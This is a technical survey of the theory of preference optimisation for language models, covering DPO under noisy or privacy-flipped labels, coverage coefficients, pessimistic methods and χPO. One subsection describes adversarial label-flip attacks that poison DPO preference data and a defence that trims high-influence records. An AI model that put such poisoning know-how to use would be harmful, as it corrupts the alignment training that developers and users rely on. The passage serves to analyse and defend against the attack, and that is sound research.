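Real labels contain noise beyond Bradley–Terry noise, because labellers also misread responses or click the wrong button. Chowdhury and colleagues model this by flipping each label with a known probability q below one half. A preference probability of p then becomes q + (1 − 2q)p, so the slope is multiplied by 1 − 2q.

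Their remedy, robust DPO, replaces the loss on each record by

[(1 − q) · L(record as observed) − q · L(record with the label reversed)] / (1 − 2q).

Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss equals the DPO loss on the clean label. If L is the clean loss and L′ is the loss with the clean label reversed, the expected numerator is (1 − q)[(1 − q)L − qL′] + q[(1 − q)L′ − qL], which simplifies to (1 − 2q)L because the L′ terms cancel. For the logistic loss, the correction subtracts q/(1 − 2q) times the implicit reward gap of the observed label from the DPO loss on that label. The corrected loss on a single record therefore has no lower limit, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that the weights have bounded length.

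The correction multiplies the bound on the number of comparisons by 1/(1 − 2q)². For a single pair, one can also compute the actual increase in the number of comparisons needed, and when the gap is large, it is far greater than this factor.

| Flip rate q | 1/(1 − 2q)² | Labels needed at a gap of 0 | Labels needed at a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 15,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 416 | 38,000 |
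| 0.1 | 1.56 | 625 | 333,000 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 10,000 | 14 million |

All the label counts are for a standard error of 0.1. At a gap of 5, upsets make up only 0.7% of clean labels, so even a flip rate of 1% produces more false upsets than real ones. The factor 1/(1 − 2q)² is a ratio of two upper bounds, and the bound for clean labels is very loose at this gap.

Without correction, random flips shrink the estimated gaps but preserve their order. With a flip probability of q = 0.4, a true gap of 2 is estimated as 0.31. Conservative DPO, a heuristic that smooths each label towards the opposite one, shrinks the estimate further, to 0.06.

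Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews, with a GPT-2 model, 10,000 training comparisons and 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The squared loss did worse than the logistic loss, unlike in the summarisation test. Given the factor of 25, the 10,000 noisy labels were equivalent to about 400 clean ones, so robust DPO's high score suggests that the task needs few comparisons.

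### Two rates for the same theorem

In their paper on changing preferences, Son and colleagues cite Chowdhury and colleagues for a regret of order n^(−1/4) and describe their own rate as comparable. But the abstract of the cited paper gives √(d/n), a rate of n^(−1/2).

Chowdhury and colleagues give both rates, for different cases. If the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the sample is invertible, they state a regret of order √(d/n). If it is not, their theorem requires a λ of at least order √(d/n), up to logarithms. The regularisation contributes an error of B√λ, which is then of order (d/n)^(1/4) and dominates when n is large. The slower rate does not come from flipped labels, since it would also appear at q = 0.

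With d = 100 and n = 170,000, (d/n)^(1/2) is 0.024 and (d/n)^(1/4) is 0.16, more than six times as large. Both papers assume that the reference policy's responses vary in every feature direction, so with enough data the sample matrix becomes invertible and close to its population value. The n^(−1/4) term then disappears from Chowdhury and colleagues' bound.

### Labels flipped for privacy

Labels are sometimes flipped deliberately to protect the labeller's privacy. In randomised response, a labeller's device reverses the label with probability 1/(e^ρ + 1) before anyone else sees it, and the learner knows this probability exactly. The parameter ρ measures the privacy loss. A smaller ρ gives more protection because the reported label reveals less about the labeller's true preference.

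Wu and colleagues fit the reward by maximum likelihood, including label flips in the predicted probabilities, then choose the policy using a cautious estimate of the reward. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this likelihood because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. This objection is weak because the loss is still lowest at the true reward.

In the bound of Wu and colleagues, n private labels at privacy level ρ are equivalent to ((e^ρ − 1)/(e^ρ + 1))² · n ordinary ones. The learner therefore needs 1.2 times as many labels as it would without privacy at ρ = 3, 4.7 times as many at ρ = 1, and about 400 times as many at ρ = 0.1. The regularised regret still falls like 1/n, and Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on n and ρ. The short form in their abstract, 1/((e^ρ − 1)²n), leaves out the factor (e^ρ + 1)², so it is accurate only for small ρ. For large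 ρ it wrongly implies that the regret vanishes at any n.

The factor e^B may also understate how many more labels a wide reward range requires. For a single pair with 10% of labels flipped, increasing the reward gap from 5 to 6 multiplies the required number of labels by 7, close to e². With clean labels, the same increase multiplies it by about e, or 2.7.

### Labels flipped by an adversary

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than random flipping. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) starts from the fact that, in log-linear DPO, flipping a label shifts the gradient of that record's loss by exactly τv, whatever the current weights are. Here v is the feature difference between the preferred and the rejected response. The gradient is −τσ(−τh)v before the flip and τσ(τh)v after it, and the difference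 is τv because σ(τh) + σ(−τh) = 1. Robust DPO can cancel the average of these shifts when the flips are random, but not when an attacker chooses them, because the flips may then all push the gradient in one direction.

A defender can compute τ‖v‖ for every record before training, without knowing which labels are false. If the attacker can flip at most m labels, the proposed defence removes the m records with the largest values, or downweights them in a softer variant. Yang and colleagues prove that the average gradient then differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by an amount of order m/n. Dividing this difference by the curvature gives a bound on the deviation in the model's weights throughout training.

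This bound does not give a sample count, because it does not shrink as n grows if the attacker controls a fixed share of the labels. It can also be very loose. Suppose d = 100, every feature difference has the maximum length of 2, the differences spread evenly over all directions, and no implicit reward gap exceeds 1. With 1% of labels flipped, the bound on the change in τθ is 7.7, yet any two values of τθ that satisfy the limit on gaps are at most 1 apart. In this example, the bound is informative only when the attacker flips fewer than about 0.13% of labels, or about 220 out of 170,000.

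Even when nobody attacks, the defence removes the records with large feature differences, which are the most informative about the weights at a given reward gap. In tests on three preference datasets, Yang and colleagues found trimming most useful when the flips were concentrated on these records.

Persistent bias among labellers lies between random error and attack. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies it in the online setting, where M sources label every episode. Over N episodes, each source's preference probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of ω. The best achievable cumulative regret is of order √(N/M) + ω, up to logarithms, so adding sources reduces only the first term. Pooling all labels as if they were unbiased can produce regret as large as ω√N. With N = 10,000, M = 4 and ω =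 100, and ignoring constants, the best regret is about 150, while pooling can produce regret of 10,000, which is as bad as never learning.

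## Coverage: which responses the data speak about

Regret can be large even when the estimated reward gaps are accurate on average over the pairs in the dataset, because the learned policy may favour responses that rarely appear in the data.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and let τ = 0.5. The reference policy generates the pairs, giving A and B a probability of 49.5% each and C a probability of 1%. Among 100 comparisons, about two pair C with a different response. C is the worst response but still wins such a comparison with a probability of about 0.19. If the dataset has two of these comparisons, C wins both about one time in 27. In that case, if every response has its own reward parameter, the likelihood keeps rising as C's estimated reward grows, and the fitted policy almost always gives C.

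A finite error can do nearly as much harm. If the learner gets A and B right but overrates C by 5, its estimated gaps are exact for 98% of the pairs in the data. Yet its policy gives C 88% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.23, compared with 1.88 for π⋆.

### From error on the data to regret

Let r̂ be the fitted reward, which for DPO is the implicit reward, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises the penalised objective for r̂. On that objective π̂ does at least as well as π⋆. The KL penalties cancel, which leaves

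J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π⋆[r − r̂] − E_π̂[r − r̂].

So an error in a response's reward matters to the extent that π⋆ or π̂ gives that response. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this inequality to connect regret with the data. Let π_D be the distribution of responses in the data, and let s be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward gaps over pairs drawn from π_D. If neither π⋆ nor π̂ makes any response more than C times as likely as π_D does, a pair of responses is at most C² times as likely as under π_D, and the regularised regret is at most C·s. Bounding the errors under π⋆ and π̂ separately improves this to √(2C)·s. Since s shrinks like √(d/n), the number of comparisons needed for a given regret then grows in proportion to C rather than C².

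The problem fixes π⋆, but π̂ depends on the labels. In the example, π⋆ makes no response more than 1.8 times as likely as it is in the data, whereas the policy based on an overestimate of C makes C 88 times as likely. So coverage of π⋆ alone is not enough for a method that relies on its estimates for every response. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) states the usual pair of bounds, in which a greedy learner needs coverage of every policy it might return and a pessimistic learner needs coverage only of a good policy.

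### Three coverage coefficients

Theorems measure coverage in different ways, and the resulting numbers can differ enormously.

- **All-policy density ratio:** the largest value of π(y|x)/π_D(y|x) over all policies, prompts and responses.
- **Single-policy density ratio:** the same maximum for one policy, usually π⋆.
- **Feature coefficient:** the smallest C such that uᵀV(π⋆)u ≤ C · uᵀV(π_D)u for every direction u. Here V(π) is the covariance of the features φ(x, y) around their mean for each prompt, averaged over prompts.

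The table gives all three for the example and for a variant with the rewards reversed, so that C is the best response. It includes two versions of the feature coefficient, one using a single feature with values 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and one using a separate feature for each response.

| Coefficient | C is the worst response | C is the best response |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy density ratio | 100 | 100 |
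| Density ratio for π⋆ | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| Feature coefficient, one shared feature | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Feature coefficient, separate features | 0.42 | 10.4 |

The all-policy ratio is 100 in both cases because the class includes the policy that always gives C. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls data that satisfy an all-policy condition highly exploratory. The condition is useless as a quantitative guide for text because, with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, some response has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ under any data distribution, so the ratio over all policies is at least 10⁴⁷⁰.

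*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that the single-policy ratio never exceeds the all-policy ratio if π⋆ is in the class, and that density ratios ignore how the model class shares information between responses. With the single shared feature, the gap between A and B determines the gap between B and C, so comparisons of the two common responses reveal the reward of the rare one. A feature coefficient below 1 means that the data vary more in the feature than the responses of π⋆ do. Separate features share no information between responses, and when C is the best response the feature coefficient is nearly as large as the density ratio, which it can never exceed.

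### Three responses, two of them compared

Suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of one in a million and splits the rest equally between A and B. The rewards are again 2, 1 and 0. Every comparison in the dataset is between A and B, so the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of π(A) to π(B). The average loss is lowest when this ratio is e², or about 7.4, whatever probability the policy gives C.

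| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Average DPO loss | Regret against π⋆ | Regularised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.00000003 (π⋆) | 0.582 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.863 | 0.117 | 0.02 | 0.582 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.50 | 0.582 | 0.94 | 4.0 |
| 0.0088 | 0.0012 | 0.99 | 0.582 | 1.86 | 8.5 |

More comparisons of A with B would not help, because the loss is the same in every row.

Song and colleagues use a version in which the reference policy gives C zero probability, so any policy that can produce C has an infinite KL divergence and a penalised objective of minus infinity. They also give the learner rewards for A and B that are accurate to within a small error and have the correct zero point, which comparisons cannot provide. Even so, if both implicit rewards are too low by 0.01 at τ = 0.5, about 2% of the probability is left for C.

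The regret is infinite partly because the reference policy's probability is exactly zero. If that probability is one in a million instead, the same 2% gives a regret of 0.12, as the table shows. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) defines the DPO loss as infinite for any policy that gives a response the reference policy never gives, which rules out the exact-zero case. This convention makes no difference in practice, because a language model's softmax gives every response some probability. The practical case is a response with a tiny probability and no comparisons.

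The loss does not determine π(C), so its final value depends on how the policy is trained. If each response has its own logit, an unnormalised log-probability, a gradient step raises one compared response's logit, lowers the other's by the same amount, and does not change C's. When A and B start with equal probabilities, this can only reduce π(C). Networks share parameters across responses, so π(C) can rise or fall. DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses, which must raise the probability of something outside the data.

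Song and colleagues simulated DPO without shared features on 500 responses, with 10,000 comparisons among 250 of them. The average probability of the other 250 rose. Plain gradient descent from a uniform start cannot cause this rise, by the argument about logits, so the optimiser, the starting point or some other part of the set-up probably did.

When responses share features, shifting probability to responses outside the data can be beneficial. In another of their simulations, 100 responses had 16 features, and all comparisons were among the first 50. The best response never appeared in the data, yet DPO raised its probability while lowering that of the preferred responses. The accompanying proof uses three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data contain only the first two. The density ratio is infinite because the third response is missing, but the shared features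 determine its reward. The printed reward weights, (10, 1), make the unseen response the worst of the three, but the argument works if they are swapped.

### What sampling from the policy adds

Song and colleagues conclude that offline contrastive methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage, meaning a finite all-policy density ratio, while two-stage training with online reinforcement learning (RL) needs only partial coverage. "Online" here describes the responses, which the policy generates during training, not the human labels.

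Their partial condition bounds the density ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Two-stage training stays in that region if the reward model's outputs lie between −r_max and r_max. The optimal policy for the fitted reward r̂ is π_ref · exp(r̂/τ)/Z, so its log-ratio to the reference policy, and hence its KL divergence, is at most 2r_max/τ. Engineers commonly clip or normalise reward models, so this limit is realistic. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward for an unseen response can take any value. In the last row of the table, DPO's implicit reward is 8.9 higher for C than for A. A reward model with outputs between 0 and 2 could at worst rate C equal to A, and the two-stage policy would then produce C about twice in a million responses.

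The protection weakens quickly as τ falls. At τ = 0.1, a reward model that scores C 2 points higher than A leads to a policy that gives C 99.9% of the time. With r_max = 1, the guarantee allows the fitted policy a density ratio of e²⁰, or about 500 million, and the KL region includes policies with much larger ratios. The theorem therefore distinguishes a bound that can be infinite from one that is finite but may be useless. The necessity half of the theorem also assumes an unstructured policy class. With shared features, DPO can do without density-ratio coverage if the class contains the right reward. If it doesn't, even full coverage may not help.

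Song and colleagues used the analysis to design a method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It minimises the DPO loss on the labelled pairs plus a small multiple of KL(π ‖ π_ref). It estimates the KL term from fresh responses sampled from the current policy, and these need no labels. In the three-response example, the rows of the table that have the same DPO loss have different KL terms. They tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia models, using three random seeds.

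| Model size | Method | GPT-4 win rate (standard deviation) | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 |

HyPO penalises KL directly, so a lower KL is expected and the win rates are more informative. The difference in win rate is clearer for the larger model. In a chat test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO, but only to 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO also had a length penalty in the chat test, so these differences may not come from the KL term alone. Generating responses also lengthened training for chat from 3 hours to 18.

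HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO. Song and colleagues accept that coverage may not explain all of online RL's advantage, and suggest that an explicit reward model may also generalise better.

### A lower bound for any fixed set of pairs

The counterexample concerns particular losses. Kim and colleagues prove a limit for every method that learns from n labelled pairs drawn from the starting policy. For some target π⋆, the average KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂) is at least of order

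min(C/n, 1/d²).

In the theorem, C is the largest feature coefficient that a starting policy can have if its weights lie within distance B of the target's. C can grow exponentially with B.

The construction uses one common response and d rare ones. The starting policy gives the common response nearly all the time and divides a small probability η equally among the rare ones. The target gives all d + 1 responses almost equally often, with half of the rare ones slightly more likely than the other half. To find the target, the learner has to identify which rare responses are in the more likely half.

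Pairs of two common responses contain no information about the pattern, and only about a 2η fraction of the comparisons involve a rare response. Each of those comparisons adds little information, because the possible targets differ only slightly. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with d, so the learner needs information of order d to identify the right one. Kim and colleagues choose the size of the differences so that n comparisons provide less than that. By Fano's inequality, which limits how often any method can identify the right pattern from limited information, every method then errs at least half the time. The resulting KL error is of order d/(ηn), and C is of order d/η.

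Suppose 10 rare responses have a combined probability of 1%. Then C is of order 1,000, about ten times the starting policy's feature coefficient, because there are ten weights to learn. In a dataset of 170,000 comparisons, about 3,400 involve a rare response, and the bound on the KL error is 0.006, leaving out constants.

The theorem's bound is capped at 1/d² because the possible targets differ only slightly from the uniform policy. With 100 rare responses sharing the same 1%, C/n is 0.06, but the cap reduces the bound to 0.0001. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many comparisons are necessary for errors above the cap. Where the theorem applies, Kim and colleagues consider the rate tight, because *Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives an upper bound of order d/n times a coverage coefficient for a variant of DPO without a reference policy.

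### Fresh pairs from the current policy

The bound does not apply to on-policy DPO because each new batch of pairs comes from the current policy. If the first batch brings the weights closer to the target, the next batch comes from a policy whose responses cover the target better. Kim and colleagues show that at distance B the coefficient C is at most e^(2B). This limit falls from 403 at a distance of 3 to 20 at 1.5 and 4.5 at 0.75, so each round can make the next one more informative.

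For an error of ε in the weights, the worst-case requirement for offline learning is of order C/ε². On-policy DPO needs, up to further logarithms, the larger of

B²/ε² and C · log(B/ε).

The paper's introduction gives only the term with the logarithm and describes the separation as exponential. The full corollary still has a 1/ε² term, though without the factor of C. With C = 10,000 and B = 10, and ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes a million comparisons offline and about 46,000 on-policy. An error of 0.01 takes 100 million offline and one million on-policy. In these formulas, on-policy sampling reduces the number of comparisons by at most a factor of C/B², which is 100 here, however small ε becomes.

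The result has demanding conditions. The policy class must be log-linear and contain π⋆, the target's responses must vary in every feature direction, and τ must be of order 1/B. The labels can be random but must be unbiased, following the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. With a biased judge, training converges to the judge's preferences. Each batch must also exceed a threshold proportional to C. Using the printed constants and setting d = 10, τB = 1 and C = 1,000, the threshold is more than 280 million pairs per round, before a logarithmic factor. The theorem is better evidence for how the error scales than for how large a batch should be.

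On-policy sampling doesn't help either if the starting policy almost never gives the best response. Xie and colleagues construct a case with two responses and one comparison per round. With constant probability, online DPO keeps a regularised regret of at least 1/8 for up to ½e^(1/(8τ)) rounds, which is about 6 rounds at τ = 0.05 and 134,000 at τ = 0.01. Their method therefore adds a bonus for exploring new responses. Kim and colleagues instead draw half of each batch from a fixed distribution, designed so that the features vary enough in every direction. Two rounds then suffice and the sample count no longer depends on C, but the method requires computing the design for every prompt.

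Better coverage may also explain why online methods outperform offline ones in practice. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) lists the greater diversity of on-policy responses as one hypothesis for this advantage. Kim and colleagues compared on-policy and offline DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a reward model as the annotator. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds and improved strongly. Offline DPO made five passes over the pairs from the first round, but levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

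Their chat test started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three passes of offline DPO raised this to 41.3%, while on-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first three rounds. Offline DPO did slightly better on some general benchmarks, including TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%).

Both tests agree with the theory, but on-policy DPO also received new labels in every round, while offline DPO reused old ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from more labelled pairs rather than better coverage. A fairer test of coverage would give the offline learner the same number of distinct labelled pairs, all sampled from the starting policy.

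### Coverage in real preference datasets

No published work appears to measure any of the three coefficients for a real preference dataset. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that a fixed dataset can hardly be expected to give enough coverage for state-of-the-art models, but it does not measure coverage.

Density ratios are hard to compute because π⋆ is unknown, though the trained policy can stand in for it. They also require the probabilities that the data-generating models assigned to their responses, and public datasets often mix responses from several models or from unknown ones.

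The HyPO experiments give some idea of how large density ratios can get. The smaller DPO model had a KL divergence of 44.9 from the reference policy. A KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so the largest density ratio is at least its exponential, about 3 × 10¹⁹. This isn't a coverage coefficient for the dataset, because the reference policy did not generate the comparisons. If it had, a guarantee based on density ratios would have been worthless for that model.

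Feature coefficients are more promising because estimating one requires only responses from the dataset, responses from the trained model to the same prompts, and a choice of features, such as the last hidden layer of the reference model. The result would depend on the features chosen, and directions in which the data barely vary would be hard to estimate, even though they matter most for coverage.

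## Pessimism: guarantees when the data cover only a good policy

A learner that relies on its reward estimate for every response needs data on every response it might give. Pessimism relaxes this requirement. A pessimistic learner scores each policy by a cautious estimate of its value, lowered when the policy's responses are rare in the data, and returns the policy with the highest score.

### The basic inequality

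Let V(π) be the expected true reward of π minus that of a fixed baseline policy. (Subtracting a baseline removes the reward's zero point, which comparisons cannot determine.) Suppose the estimate V_low never exceeds V for any policy, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises V_low. Then for every comparison policy π°,

V(π°) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π°) − V_low(π̂) ≤ V(π°) − V_low(π°).

The first step holds because V_low(π̂) is at most V(π̂), and the second because no policy has a higher cautious estimate than π̂. The left side is the regret, since the baseline cancels. The right side depends only on π°, not on the learned policy.

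If an ordinary estimate is within b(π) of V(π) for every policy π, subtracting b(π) gives a valid lower bound V_low(π), and the policy that maximises V_low has regret at most 2b(π°). A greedy learner maximises the ordinary estimate instead, so its regret bound is b(π°) + b(π̂), where π̂ is the policy it chooses and b(π̂) can be very large.

Suppose labellers have compared response A with B 400 times and preferred A 292 times. They have compared C with B only once, and preferred C.

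| Response | Record against B | Maximum-likelihood gap over B | 95% lower bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 292 wins in 400 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| C | 1 win in 1 | infinite | −2.94 |

The likelihood of C's single win keeps rising with C's reward, so the greedy learner estimates an infinite reward for C and picks it. No finite KL penalty changes that choice. The lower bound for C is −2.94, the reward gap at which C would win 5% of the time. A learner that maximises the lower bound picks A, and C would have to win nine comparisons out of nine to overtake A.

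If C really is the best response, the cautious learner misses it. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is weak when the learner is compared with policies that the data cover badly.

### Confidence sets

The most direct way to get a cautious estimate is to collect every reward function that fits the labels reasonably well and score each policy by the worst of them. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2023 for rewards that are linear in d features. Their set contains all weights θ within a radius c_n of the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂, in the norm of their error bound. Let u(π) be the average feature vector under π minus the average under the baseline policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest value in the set is

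V_low(π) = θ̂·u(π) − c_n · √( u(π)ᵀ (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹ u(π) ).

Regret is then at most twice the second term at π°. With 100 features, 170,000 comparisons and no reward gap above 1, c_n is about 0.12, ignoring constants. Suppose π° raises one feature by 1 over the baseline. If feature differences in the data have a mean square of 0.25 in that direction, the bound on regret is 0.48. If the mean square is 0.0001, the bound is 24, which is useless.

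The computation is manageable with fixed features, since it needs one d × d matrix and the average features under the current policy. But the confidence set is valid only if the reward is linear in these features, and training a network changes its features.

Zhan and colleagues extended the idea in 2023 to general reward classes and multi-step decisions. *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) describes their method as maximising a policy's advantage over the data-collecting policy under the worst reward and transition model in two confidence sets. The method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, and the data need to cover only one good policy. However, nobody knows how to run it on neural networks, because scoring a single policy requires searching a complicated function class for the worst member that still fits the data.

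### An adversarial reward becomes a supervised term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the hard boundary of the confidence set with a penalty for fitting the labels badly. Their theoretical method returns the policy that maximises

min_r { η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r) }.

Here L(r) is the average Bradley–Terry loss of the reward r on the labels, and the minimum is taken over the reward class. The weight η sets how much worse a reward may fit the labels in exchange for a lower policy score.

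The proof again involves only π°. Let C be the largest ratio of a reward's error in V(π°) to its root-mean-square error on the data's reward gaps. A reward with error e on the data lowers the estimate for π° by at most C·e but raises the expected loss by about c·e², where c comes from the curvature of the logistic function. The largest value of ηC·e − c·e² over e is η²C²/(4c). Dividing by η and adding the sampling error gives regret of order ηC²/c + 1/(ηn), plus τ · KL(π° ‖ π_ref) for the penalty. With η and τ both of order 1/√n, regret is of order (C² + 1)/√n. The full theorem also has a factor of (1 + exp(R))², where R is the largest possible reward, and a factor that depends on the size of the reward class.

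C is squared because η does not depend on C. Setting η proportional to 1/(C√n) would reduce C² to C, but C is unknown.

To avoid training against a changing reward, Liu and colleagues swap the minimum and the maximum. For a fixed reward r, the best policy π_r has the familiar closed form, and the penalised part equals E[τ log Z(x)] − E_base[r]. Writing r as τ log(π_r/π_ref) + τ log Z(x) cancels the intractable sum. What remains, apart from a constant, is

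L_DPO(θ) − ητ · E[log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from the baseline policy.

If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on those responses. It adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes the log-probabilities of those responses. Other researchers had already added such a term, without a theory of why it helped.

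The term removes an ambiguity in DPO. In the earlier example, where every comparison was between A and B, a policy that gave the unseen response C 99% of the time had the same DPO loss as π⋆, but its supervised loss is 4.97, compared with 0.37 for π⋆. The term does not prevent overfitting to noisy labels, however. If the data contain only one comparison, which A won, the combined loss is lowest when the policy always gives A.

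The theorem's constants are also far from the values commonly used. With 170,000 comparisons, R = 1 and a reward class with a log-complexity of 100, the theorem sets τ to 0.0024 and the weight on the supervised term to about 0.00002.

### Where the supervised term fails

Swapping the minimum and the maximum requires a condition that holds for convex reward classes, such as linear rewards with bounded weights. The condition may not hold for neural rewards, because the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of another network of the same size. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that DPO with a supervised term can fail without convexity.

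Their example has one prompt and four responses. The reference policy produces A with probability ½, B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, and D otherwise. Both reward functions in the class assign ½ to A and 0 to D, but one assigns 1 to B and 0 to C, and the other does the reverse. Suppose B's true reward is 1. With a probability of about 0.135, none of the n comparisons includes B or C, so both reward functions fit the data equally well.

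The supervised term does not break the tie, because the two candidate policies differ only in swapping the probabilities of B and C, and the reference policy gives B and C equally often. The learner may therefore return the policy that favours C, which is worthless. The original max–min objective does better because it scores each policy under both rewards, and always giving A is worth ½ under either. If the class also contained the average of the two rewards, the supervised term would select it, and B and C would look no better than A.

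In 2024, Xiang Ji and colleagues proposed self-play with an adversarial critic, which also keeps the max–min structure. According to Huang and colleagues, this method needs the data to cover only a good policy, but it solves a DPO-like problem about 1/ε² times to reach accuracy ε, or about 10,000 times for an accuracy of 0.01. It also makes the unusual assumption that for every policy π in the class, some other policy π′ in the class makes τ log(π/π′) equal to the true reward, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt.

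### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues get a pessimistic guarantee from a small change to DPO, which they call χ²-preference optimisation (χPO). DPO's implicit reward is τ log w, where w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). χPO uses τ(w + log w) instead. The loss on a record is

−log σ( clip[ τ(w⁺ + log w⁺) − τ(w⁻ + log w⁻) ] ),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses, and the clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R. Training costs the same as for DPO.

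When ratios are well below 1, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves like DPO, but the new term dominates when ratios are large. At τ = 0.1, raising w from 100 to 200 adds 0.07 to DPO's implicit reward but 10.07 to χPO's. Rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so a policy that fits them must keep its ratios small.

The added term corresponds to a penalty on the χ²-divergence, ½E_ref[(w − 1)²], on top of the KL penalty. The derivation follows that of DPO. The KL penalty is kept because, with a χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give a response a probability of exactly zero, where the formula linking reward to policy does not hold. Any positive weight up to 1 on the logarithm gives the same guarantee.

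#### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Let C(π) = E_π[w] be the average density ratio of a policy. It equals 1 plus twice the χ²-divergence. If e is the error of an estimated reward, then

E_π|e| = E_ref[w|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) · √(E_ref[e²]) = √C(π) · √(E_ref[e²]).

The χ²-divergence measures how much an error under the reference policy can grow when the policy changes. KL divergence can be small even when this growth is very large. For example, if a policy gives a response half the time and the reference policy gives it once in a million, the KL divergence is 6.2, but C(π) is about 250,000. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 under the reference policy could then become an average error of 5 under the new policy. At τ = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.62, while the χ² penalty is 12,500.

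Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy can make a response up to about e^(R/τ) times as likely as the reference policy does. With the χ² term, the limit is of order 1 + R/τ. For R = 1 and τ = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

The table shows this effect in the four-response example, assuming that n = 1,000 and that both methods have ended up with the wrong reward, the one that favours C. Regret is relative to always giving A.

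| τ | DPO: probability of C | DPO: regret | χPO: probability of C | χPO: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.957 | 0.478 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.128 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| 0.15 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.067 |

The same τ restrains χPO more than DPO because χPO has a second penalty, so the fair comparison is between each method's lowest regret in the table. This is 0.030 for DPO and 0.003 for χPO. At τ = 0.05, DPO also lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.04, although A is the best response in the data.

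In this example, DPO is still tolerable if τ is about 1/log n, since its regret then shrinks like n^(−1/2). But on other problems, many common responses may be worse than A by an amount close to τ. A KL-penalised policy then keeps producing them and loses reward of order τ, so its regret is of order 1/log n and halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons. Huang and colleagues extend the lower bound to every τ with a more elaborate construction, in which DPO converges exponentially more slowly than χPO.

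#### The theorem

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels, pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, rewards between 0 and R with R ≥ 1, and a finite policy class Π. The class must contain the optimal policy for the combined penalty, and no policy in it may have an implicit reward gap above V. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of χPO against every comparison policy π° at once is at most of order

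V e^(2R) · √( C(π°) log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + τ · C(π°) + V² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ) / (τn).

With the best τ for a given π°, the last two terms are no larger than the first, so the number of comparisons needed for a regret of ε is on the order of V² e^(4R) C(π°) log(|Π|/δ)/ε². This number depends on the coverage of π° but not of any other policy.

The factor e^(2R) appears because comparisons with a large reward gap carry little information. If V = 2R, C(π°) = 2, log(|Π|/δ) = 100 and n = 170,000, the first term, ignoring constants, is 0.5 for R = 1 and 83 for R = 3. The bound is therefore weak even in a favourable case, and it is useful mainly for showing which coverage matters.

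The proof starts from the fact that χPO fits its implicit reward by maximum likelihood, so the root-mean-square error s of the reward gaps is small for pairs from the reference policy. The central lemma then shows that the χPO policy maximises the penalised objective for its own implicit reward. That puts the penalty to work for the learned policy, although the loss never computes a divergence. Up to constants, regret is at most

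[ √C(π°) · s + τC(π°) ] + [ √C(π̂) · s − τC(π̂)/2 ].

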